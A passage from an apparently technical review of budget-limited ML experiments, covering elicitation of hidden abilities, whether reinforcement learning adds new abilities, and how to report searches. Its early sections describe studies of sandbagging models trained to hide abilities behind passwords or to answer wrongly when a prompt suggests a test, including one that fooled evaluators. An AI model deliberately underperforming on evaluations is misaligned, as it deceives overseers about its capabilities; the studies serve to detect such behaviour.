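In the main password-locked experiments, Le and colleagues measured the honest value with the password in the prompt, but an evaluator who has the password doesn't need elicitation. The result shows that a small change to the activations can unlock the ability, but not how likely an evaluator without the password is to find that change.

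None of these experiments is large enough to estimate search power precisely. If a method succeeds on five locked models out of five, its true power could still be as low as 0.55, because a method with that power would succeed on all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Showing with the same confidence that the power is at least 0.9 would take 29 successes in a row.

### Recovering an ability or teaching it

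A higher score after fine-tuning can mean that the training revealed an ability or that it taught one. Researchers can tell which by looking at the model's score with the password if the model is password-locked, but they have to rely on less direct tests for an ordinary model.

The amount of training data helps show whether fine-tuning taught a model something new or drew on what it already knew. A single worked solution cannot contain the methods for thousands of other maths problems, so a large rise in score after one demonstration must come mostly from what the model already knew. The same reasoning applies to a few hundred MMLU answers, because the correct letters for 300 questions carry at most 600 bits and the validation set had about 3,000 other questions from many subjects. The argument no longer holds with tens of thousands of examples.

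Another check is to train a model on answers that are mostly wrong. If it improves, it cannot have learned the right answers from them. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on more output from the weak models they were already imitating, and correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The extra training probably weakened the lock. The gain was much smaller than the one from good demonstrations, so it explains little of the main result, but it shows that some training can reveal an ability without demonstrating it.

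However, if unrelated training has no effect, that is only weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied two versions of Llama-3.3-70B that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had trained to hide abilities. One correct demonstration from the test itself restored full performance in both. Demonstrations from tasks on which the models were not sandbagging did not, and neither did training the models not to refuse requests. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that demonstrations from one locked subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password, so how far training carries over evidently depends on how the ability was hidden.

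The most direct test is to give the same training to a model known to lack the ability. If it improves as much as the model being tested, the training probably taught something, such as the expected answer format. Taylor and colleagues found that some models with nothing deliberately hidden also improved after training on correct demonstrations. This makes it harder to tell whether a model was sandbagging, but the higher score is still a better lower bound on what the model can do.

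Models that certainly lack an ability are hard to find. The rules of Taylor's experiment did not allow the honest models to score more than five percentage points below the originals they came from. The organisers could not reliably tell whether a weakened model had lost an ability or was hiding it.

The boundary between recovering an ability and teaching a new one also depends on the budget. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can produce in practice with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. They call training elicitation if it makes those behaviours more likely and creation if it adds new ones. The limit is necessary because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in a strict sense it can already produce nearly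 anything.

They illustrate this with a standard formula for reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal result gives an answer y the probability

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where p₀(y) is its original probability, R(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a correct answer has reward 1 and an original probability of 1 in 10,000, wrong answers have reward 0, and β is 0.1. The odds of a correct answer are multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to 69%. In one sense, this training only reweighted what the model could already do. But an evaluator who sampled 100 answers before training would have had a 1% chance of seeing a correct one, and would probably have said that the training created the ability.

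How much the distinction matters for safety depends on who will have access to the model. If the public can only send prompts, they cannot use an ability that needs extensive training. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can train the model too, so what matters is how much data and computing the ability would take. Experiments on password-locked models do not measure this, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, because they only test whether a search finds abilities that a prompt could have revealed.

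### Whether hidden abilities resemble natural ones

Some models underperform even though nobody trained them to hide an ability behind a password. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Methods that bring out hidden abilities in password-locked models may be less effective in such cases, and the paper gives three reasons. A password is a simple condition, while a natural weakness may depend on the context in complicated ways. The locked models had also been trained specifically to perform the hidden task well, so the ability may be unusually easy to bring out. And the weak answers they imitated were sometimes correct, so reinforcement learning had some correct answers to reward.

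The team tested whether locks added by fine-tuning are unusually easy to remove. They trained small, 18-million-parameter transformers to apply simple functions in sequence to a list of digits. Some models had the lock from the start of training, and others received it afterwards. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but they did eventually unlock. This is reassuring, though a toy task is weak evidence about a large model that learned an ability from scattered internet text.

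Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B to sandbag without a password, answering incorrectly whenever the prompt suggested a test. It scored 85% without such a hint and 4% with one, even when the hint was worded in a new way. Their steering method recovered 99% of the difference. But the directions that controlled sandbagging depended on whether a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused it, and a direction found for one kind of sandbagging did not work on another.

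A score of 4% on multiple-choice questions is suspicious. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that chooses valid answers and is almost always wrong must be using knowledge of the right ones. A model that imitates a weaker one doesn't produce such a suspicious score. The locks in these experiments range from obvious to well disguised, but natural failures may be messier than any of them. The measured success rates are probably higher than they would be for naturally latent abilities, and nobody knows by how much.

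### When the answer is cut short

A test can also miss an ability because it cuts the answer off too soon. Language models solve maths problems more reliably when they write out their reasoning, but evaluators usually limit the length of the answer. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) raised this limit from 192 to 768 tokens on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

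| Model | 192 tokens | 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 1.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, base | 19.5% | 78.0% |

With output limited to 192 tokens, fine-tuning seems to raise the 9B model's score by 13 points, but with a limit of 768 it seems to lower the score by 9.5 points. The fine-tuned model had learned to answer briefly, so the higher limit barely helped it, while the base model had been reaching the 192-token limit before it finished.

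The longer limit may not settle the comparison either. The 4B model scored more than three times as high as the larger 9B model, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability was still lowering the 9B model's score. The fine-tuned model's 14.5% also does not show that training destroyed its ability to reason, since a prompt that asks for full working might bring the longer answers back. Gan and colleagues recommend a limit at which both models finish by themselves, which rules out truncation as an explanation but not a learned habit of answering briefly.

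The required answer format can have an equally large effect. Without further training, one base model's accuracy on a science test varied by up to 70 points when only the answer format changed, for example from plain text to JSON, a structured data format. The team also trained models on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Training with one format raised accuracy in that format by 41 to 46 points but had almost no effect in the other three, so a test in one of those would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

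### What evaluators can conclude

Taylor and colleagues also tested whether evaluators can find hidden abilities when they don't know where to look. One team prepared five models, two of them sandbagging, and another team had to identify those two. In the first phase, the evaluators spent up to 160 person-hours reading answers, changing prompts and probing activations, but were not allowed to train the models. They classified only one of the five correctly. One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, had learned to imitate a weaker model so well that the evaluators described it as "the only model that should be deployed".

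In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model. Training on a single correct demonstration exposed Cedar's sandbagging, but the team still classified only two models correctly. They ran out of time before training the other sandbagging model on the hacking task where it was underperforming. Later analysis showed that this training would probably have exposed it.

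The paper recommends that developers train models on correct demonstrations of the test itself to remove possible sandbagging. It gives no detection rate, because ten models and one team of evaluators are too few to estimate it. Success on both sandbagging models is compatible with a power as low as 0.22.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* found that the success of some attacks that alter a model's weights or activations correlated with the success of prompt-based attacks held back for comparison. A fine-tuning test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. Some researchers go further and describe such results as upper bounds, including Le and colleagues, who call them "upper-bound estimates".

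Even if fine-tuning and prompting scores are correlated, the fine-tuning score may not be an upper bound on what prompting can achieve. On the password-locked Mistral base model, prompting with five examples scored 30 points higher than fine-tuning, so a developer who treated the fine-tuning score as a ceiling would have badly underestimated prompting. The fine-tuning score is also only a lower bound on what someone who can alter the weights could get the model to do.

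A developer can allow for this by adding a safety margin, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends. Experiments with hidden abilities give some idea of how large the margin should be. Qwen3-32B scored on average 10 points lower on MMLU after fine-tuning on four demonstrations than after fine-tuning on 16. A 10-point margin would cover that average shortfall, but not the run that apparently failed, which scored about 45 points too low. Repeating the training a few times would handle such failures better than a wider margin, unless all the runs share the same fault.

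## Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

The difference between revealing an ability and teaching one is also central to a dispute about reinforcement learning, the training behind language models' recent improvement in maths and programming. Some researchers think it only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give. Others have found problems that a model solves after training but did not solve before it in 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts. Both sides rely on limited searches, because the number of attempts was capped and most of the training runs lasted a few hundred steps.

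### Success over many attempts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or by running code on test cases. A correct answer usually earns a reward of 1 and any other answer 0. GRPO, which favours answers that beat the average of their group, gives answer i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

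Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every answer in a group fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries gets a correct answer in fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries, that chance is 12% with 128 samples and 63% with 1,000. A model can therefore fail 128 times in a row on a problem it sometimes solves.

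To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k).

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain no correct one. With 256 samples and 2 correct answers, pass@1 is below 1% and pass@128 is 75%. The estimate is unbiased, but most of the dispute is about large values of k, where a single lucky sample can change it. When k equals n, only one selection is possible, so the estimate for a problem is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

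### The case for sharpening

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The maths experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The six maths benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024, a difficult competition for school students. Other experiments tested models on programming and on maths problems with images. The models usually had 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts at each problem.

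With one attempt, the trained models were ahead, in one case by nearly 30 points. As the number of attempts increased, the starting models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
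|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that training sharpens what the starting model already does, and that the starting model limits what the trained model can do. Other results in the paper support the first conclusion. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved 19 of the same problems.

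The paper also has a good positive control. A model trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its starting model at every k. Pass@k can therefore detect new abilities when training adds them. The 13-parameter adapter mentioned earlier is also consistent with sharpening, because 13 numbers can store very little of a new mathematical method.

A test based on perplexity is less convincing. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's answers to two AIME problems had low perplexity under the starting model, which the team took as evidence that the starting model could have produced them. But suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on one step that the starting model takes once in 10,000 attempts. That step raises the perplexity of the whole answer by less than 1%, so the test would hardly detect it.

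The claim about a limit goes further than the data support. Yue and colleagues use the starting model's pass@256 as an upper bound, but that score comes from a search with 256 samples. Reinforce++, one of the six training algorithms they compared, finished about half a point above this bound on all three problem sets. These differences amount to a few problems and are best treated as ties. The fall of 5 points after 450 steps is much harder to dismiss.

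### Problems the starting model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, created a task that no model could have seen before. They turned Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots, into a small programming language, and generated 742 training problems and 100 test problems of one type. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved all of them.

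Ordinary GRPO failed on this task because there were no correct answers to reinforce. The team therefore first rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed. With this reward alone, progress stopped after about 100 steps, and almost no programs were fully correct. They then rewarded only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before jumping to nearly 100%, so a team with a budget of 400 steps for this stage would have reported a failure.

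This existence result refutes any general claim that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what it could do in 128 attempts before training. The result is narrow, because the partial rewards gave the model information that a plain right-or-wrong reward does not, and the test problems were of the same type as the training problems. In separate experiments with simulated bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems but did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

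Earlier in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* that longer training expands what a model can solve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ProRL training run as about 2,000 steps with a batch size of 64, on a mix of reasoning tasks. Training the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, took 16,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). According to Sun and colleagues, the expansion appeared in letter puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks, where the starting model did poorly. The run also used several techniques to keep training stable and the answers varied, so it differed from ordinary training in more than length.

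A shorter run can have the same effect on suitable tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 maths problems for 200 steps and gave it 1,024 attempts per test problem. Pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, another Reasoning Gym task, but fell on most maths benchmarks, even though pass@1 rose on them. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark.

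Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling average can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%, so more training on it can barely raise that score. The training can still make the model's answers less varied, so that it stops solving some other problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems for 140 steps (about 20 passes through the data). On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

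A further test used 265 problems, drawn from three benchmarks, that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once. It solved only 27 of the 70 more than once in 256 attempts, and only 3 five or more times. An unchanged model with a low success rate would also solve some of these problems if it had another 256 attempts.

A better test using the same data is to compare how many problems went from no successes to five or more with how many did the reverse. If training had changed nothing, the two counts would be about equal. By the end of training, 3 problems had gone up in this way and 32 had gone down, so the losses are real. One of the 3 gains is also hard to explain by chance, because that problem had at least ten correct answers.

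Chen and colleagues also changed the training to ignore problems that the model solved in at least half of its eight attempts, and to give most weight to those it never solved. The trained model's pass@256 then matched or exceeded the starting model's on all four benchmarks. The only large gain was on AIME 2025, from 53% to 63%, which is 3 problems out of 30 in a single run. This is good evidence that training need not reduce coverage, but weak evidence that training expands it.

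Cai and colleagues found a larger effect. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, compared with a loss of 0.5 points for ordinary reinforcement learning. However, they first trained the models on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 selected problems in each of three rounds. The gain therefore reflects a combination of methods, and the solutions may have brought out abilities the models already had, as a few demonstrations did in the password-locked models.

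The number of steps is a poor guide to how much training these studies used:

| Study | Training problems | Steps | Answers generated in training | Attempts per test problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, own runs | 2,000 maths | 450 | 460,000 | 256 |
| Sun and colleagues | 742 puzzles | over 450 | about 350,000 in the 450 steps before the jump | 128 |
| Chen and colleagues | 7,500 maths | 140 | 1.1 million | 256 |
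| Cheng and colleagues | 48,000 maths | 200 | 1.6 million | 1,024 |

Cheng's 200 steps produced more than three times as many answers as Yue's 450.

### What counts as new

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. A base model assigns some probability to almost every text, so the claim that an ability was "already in the base model" only makes sense with a stated number of attempts.

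Even when the number of attempts is stated, sharpening and new ability can be the same thing. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument about long chains of reasoning, whose difficulty it calls a multiplicative barrier. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.6. It solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, and pass@256 is about 1%. If training raises the probability to 0.9 per step, the model succeeds in 12% of attempts and pass@256 is practically 100%. The model has only improved at steps it could already do, but to anyone testing it, a problem that looked unsolvable now looks easy.

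Cheng and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Changing how often it chooses each existing strategy can raise or lower pass@k, so a higher pass@1024 does not prove that training created a new strategy. They also compared the strategies of the starting and trained models directly, using 16 answers per question from each. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in the starting model's 16 answers. That figure is hard to interpret because a strategy that the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

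Researchers also disagree about whether training can combine skills that a model already has. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a task in which a model must reach a target number using given numbers. Skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over to longer problems and to arrangements of operations that had not appeared in training. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two maths skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) may explain some of the difference. In that study, reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain calculations if earlier fine-tuning had included short chains, but had no effect otherwise.

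*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the model's internals and concludes that training changes the final choice of output, but not how the model represents arithmetic errors. This supports the view that reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities in arithmetic, though it does not rule out the combinations of skills found in Countdown.

### How many failures make an absence

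If a model fails all 128 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 128 attempts 5% of the time. With 1,024 failures, the upper limit is 0.3%. In either case the model may still solve the problem occasionally, and reinforcement learning can amplify a rare success once it appears.

A solution that the model rarely finds may never appear in training, however. Yue's longest run went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, with eight answers each time, or about 230 attempts per problem. A solution that the model finds once in 1,000 attempts would have had a 21% chance of appearing at least once if its probability had stayed the same. Training on other problems can make it even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses at large k occur on these rarely solved problems, where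 a model can settle on a wrong approach before it has sampled a right one.

Lucky guesses complicate the count in the other direction. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Guessing also favours the starting model, because its answers vary more. Yue and colleagues removed the 12 AIME problems, out of 30, that a model could guess without reasoning, and the curves looked much the same. They also read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing is unlikely to explain why the curves cross. The curves also cross on programming problems, which are much harder to pass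 by luck.

The remaining disagreement is about whether short training runs show what reinforcement learning can do. Continuing Yue's training would probably not help, since pass@256 was still falling at 450 steps. But using 32 answers per problem instead of 8 improved pass@128 slightly, even though the team could run only 220 steps. The team leaves open whether a model trained on a larger scale could overtake the starting model. Their evidence is strong for common training methods on standard maths and programming problems, but Sun's result shows that it does not extend to reinforcement learning in general.

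### Forecasting a ceiling

If short runs are unreliable, researchers can try to predict where longer ones would end. Khatri and colleagues fit the curve

R(x) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (m/x)^s),

where x is the computing time, R₀ the score at the start and A the ceiling. Half of the total gain comes by time m, and s sets how steeply the score rises.

In their largest test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. They fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave a ceiling of 0.645, and compared its predictions with the rest of the run. The later scores followed the curve closely and levelled off near 0.65.

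This tests the curve on data that the fit had not used, but the test is not very demanding. According to the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. Even if the model had started from a score of zero, the curve would predict a rise of only about 3 points over that second 50,000 hours. The ceilings from three smaller repeated runs differed enough for the team to adopt an error margin of 2 points. The test rules out a rapid further rise, but it gives little evidence about slow improvement over much longer training.

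The estimated ceiling also depends on the type of curve. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. When the team left out the results before 5,000 hours, the power law's estimate fell to 0.74, while their own curve still gave 0.645, which counts in its favour.

In the notation of the first section, A estimates R\*, the best result that one procedure would ever reach, and a better procedure can raise it. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so a forecast from the less precise version would have put the limit on what the model could learn 9 points too low. In another, allowing longer answers raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645.

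These ceilings also cannot show whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities, because they apply to the average success rate per attempt. A model's pass@1 can level off while its pass@256 rises or falls.

Cheng and colleagues compared the same curve with a line that has no ceiling, a straight line in the logarithm of computing time. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs and continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computing time. Up to step 200, the two were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the straight line predicted the maths-only run better, while the curve with a ceiling did better on average for the run that included programming. Predictions were less reliable for programming and planning tests than for maths tests. A good fit to a short run therefore does not show whether there is a ceiling or where it is.

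## How to run and report a budget-limited experiment

One score at one budget does not show whether the search was nearly finished or had barely started. Researchers can find out by measuring the score at other budgets and running the same search on cases where they already know the answer.

### Results at several budgets

A budget curve gives the result at several budgets, such as 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 256,000 steps. Each point has to come from a complete run that ends with its own learning-rate decay. Training usually ends this way because smaller updates let the optimiser settle. A model halfway through a long run hasn't been through this decay, so it usually scores worse than a model from a finished run with the same number of steps.

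Unfinished runs can also rank methods incorrectly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimisers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The loss curves of different optimisers sometimes crossed several times during learning-rate decay, so the optimiser with the lowest loss partway through did not always finish with the lowest loss.

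The runs can share most of their steps if researchers copy one long run for each budget and decay the learning rate separately in each copy, as Tan and colleagues did. If the decay takes up the last fifth of each of the five budgets above, the shared run takes 204,800 steps and the decays take 99,200, for a total 19% above the longest run alone. When each budget is twice the one before, the extra steps always stay below 20% of the longest run.

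The change per doubling of the budget summarises the curve. In Tan's experiments, the first doubling raised storage by 5% to 17% and the last by 2% to 7%. These figures are more useful than the word "converged", because readers can judge what another doubling might add. They don't give an upper limit, because even a steady gain of 3% per doubling would add up to 34% over ten doublings.

Researchers who want to call runs converged should choose a rule beforehand, such as an improvement of less than 1% over the last doubling of steps, and report the share of runs that met it. If 12 of 50 runs were still improving when they ran out of steps, the average score is too low by an unknown amount.

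### Restarts and learning rates

Suppose one run in five reaches a good solution. Five runs from different random seeds have a 67% chance of including a good one, and it takes 14 to raise the chance above 95%. Reporting how many runs succeeded, as well as the best result, lets other researchers work out how many runs they would need.

Restarts with the same unsuitable learning rate may all fail, so each system in a comparison also needs its own learning-rate sweep. Using the same rate for all of them favours whichever system it suits. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, the variant LoRA-GA beat ordinary LoRA by 11 points on maths problems at a learning rate of 0.000001. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times as large, so it can learn even at a tiny rate. But across the whole sweep, ordinary LoRA reached a higher peak than most of the variants tested.

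Such sweeps are uncommon. *Learning Rate Matters* examined 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. Many of the papers that tuned their settings reported only the best score, so readers cannot tell whether the range tested included each method's best rate. A sweep should continue until the score gets worse on both sides of the best rate, and the paper should state the range tested.

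A poorly tuned baseline can account for most of an apparent improvement. Several papers had reported that new optimisers train language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard optimiser. Wen's team found that tuning only the learning rate could make a widely used AdamW baseline up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned baseline, no new optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

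The same problem occurs in much smaller experiments. *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* (2026) compares optimisers on problems such as filling in the missing entries of a table. In nearly all of its 19 settings, the optimisers ranked differently at a default learning rate than after each was tuned separately.

The number of settings an experiment needs to try depends on how rare good settings are. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used small models to look for a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as its size and training data grow, although small models had seemed too unreliable for this. The pattern did not appear with 4 or 16 random settings at each size. It appeared with 64, and 256 gave an accurate law.

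Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable error, compared with 28.1% among models with 134 million. Four random settings would therefore include at least one this good 28% of the time for the small models and 73% of the time for the larger ones. Reaching 95% takes 37 settings for the small models and 10 for the larger ones. Small models need more tries, but the smallest take less than an hour to train on one graphics processor.

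### The expected best score

Trying more settings tends to raise the best score even when the method stays the same. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed reporting the expected best score for every number of settings up to the number tried.

Suppose researchers choose the settings at random. Let F(v) be the share of observed scores that are at most v, and F(v−) the share that are below v. The best of n scores is at most v only if all n are, which has probability F(v)^n. The expected best score is therefore

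E(n) = Σ v × [F(v)^n − F(v−)^n],

where the sum runs over the different scores v.

Suppose five settings of method A score 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.64, and five settings of method B score 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80. With n = 1, each score has a weight of 0.2, so the result is the average. With n = 5, the highest score has a weight of 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67 and the next has 0.8⁵ − 0.6⁵ = 0.25.

| Settings tried | Expected best, method A | Expected best, method B |
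|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

A team that can do only one run should choose A, while a team that can do five should choose B. But B's advantage depends on a single score of 0.80. If repeating that run gave 0.62 instead, B's expected best of five would fall to 0.61, below A's.

*Show Your Work* reports a real case of this kind, in classifying film reviews. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected score with up to about 10 settings tried, and a neural network did better after that. Comparing them by the number of settings may be unfair, because the network took 39 seconds to train on a graphics processor and logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary one. In the time needed to train one network, a researcher could try about 25 settings of logistic regression. A second curve, plotted against computing time,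 would show whether this matters.

A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be sound if the method with less tuning wins, since tuning it more would not reverse the result. If the other method wins, its extra tuning may be the reason.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula tends to give values that are too low. It draws from the observed scores with replacement, so the same score can come up several times. They proposed averaging the maximum over all groups of n scores drawn without replacement, which removes the bias. In the example with n = 5, there is only one such group, so the estimate for method B is its best score, 0.80.

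Removing the bias makes the estimate less stable. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues compared the estimators in simulations in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). The unbiased estimator had the highest variance, and the original formula had the lowest mean squared error, which combines bias and variance. They also drew samples of 15 to 30 results from real tuning runs of two text classifiers, and the unbiased estimator picked the wrong classifier more often. They recommend the original formula, although this evidence comes from one simulated distribution and one pair of classifiers. The estimates differ most when n is close to the number of settings tried, so the curve is least reliable there.

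Confidence intervals need similar care. Researchers often calculate them with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores. In Tang's simulations with 50 settings, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at n = 20. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands with exact coverage for any distribution of scores, but these bands are uninformative for large n. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) extends the curve beyond the settings tried by assuming a simple shape for the error near its minimum, so its bands are only as reliable as that assumption. In its tests with 48 settings, the assumption-free bands became uninformative after 8, while the new ones continued past 48.

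The winning setting also needs a test on fresh data, because its original score tends to be too high, as *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) explains. Suppose 50 settings all have a true accuracy of 70%, and researchers test each on a different set of 400 questions. The best of the 50 will score about 75% through luck alone.

### When short runs give the wrong order

To save computing time, researchers often compare methods in short runs and train only the winner for longer. This works if the methods rank in the same order after longer training. Zela, Klein and colleagues tested this in *Towards Automated Deep Learning* (2018) by training image classifiers with different architectures and settings for up to three hours. The table gives the rank correlation between errors at different training times. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means no relation.

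| | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 seconds | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 20 minutes | | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 1 hour | | | 0.86 |

Rankings changed little when training time tripled, but the ranking after 400 seconds was almost unrelated to the ranking after three hours.

The search mostly gave longer runs to classifiers that had done well in shorter ones, so each correlation covers a different group. Within a single group, correlations of 0.87 between 400 seconds and 20 minutes and 0.88 between 20 minutes and one hour would imply a correlation of at least 0.53 between 400 seconds and one hour, but the reported value is 0.31. The near-zero correlation therefore applies mainly to classifiers that already looked good, and runs of 400 seconds might still be useful for discarding the worst.

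It is safer to increase training time in small steps and drop some of the candidates at each step. Zela's search did this. By default, it kept the best third and tripled their training time.

Short runs are most likely to mislead when one option learns faster and another ends up better. After 400 seconds, networks with fewer blocks of layers in their first part did better on average, but after an hour the number of blocks hardly mattered. Among three sizes of another network, the medium one had the lowest error after three hours, 3.4% compared with 4.2% for the largest. The largest had done best when other researchers trained these networks for far longer.

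Comparisons of training data can be just as fragile. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. A slight increase in the learning rate changed which version came out better. Rankings were much more stable with a tiny learning rate, and across 23 datasets their correlation with the rankings from a tuned billion-parameter model rose above 0.95. This method ranks datasets with little compute, but it cannot show how good the results would be after proper tuning.

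### Positive and negative controls

Researchers can measure a search's power by planting what they are looking for in several test cases, then running the search on them with the same budget and settings as in the main experiment.

If the search finds all 20 of 20 planted cases, its power is above 0.86 with 95% confidence, because 0.86²⁰ is about 5%. With that power, a failed search lowers a 50% chance that there was something to find to at most about 12%. If the search finds only 18 of the 20, its power could be as low as 0.72.

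These figures hold only for cases like the ones planted, and planted cases may be too easy, as with password-locked models. Researchers should vary the difficulty and report the success rate at each level. If they use planted cases to improve the search, they need new cases to measure the search's power.

Tan and colleagues varied the difficulty by changing how often each secret appeared in the training data. After supervised fine-tuning, an adapter stored on average 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number that had appeared once, 18.9 bits after four appearances and 23.8 after sixteen. These results also served as a positive control for the reinforcement learning experiment, where they found no stored secrets. The same adapter and measurement had detected secrets after supervised training, so the null result was not due to a measurement failure.

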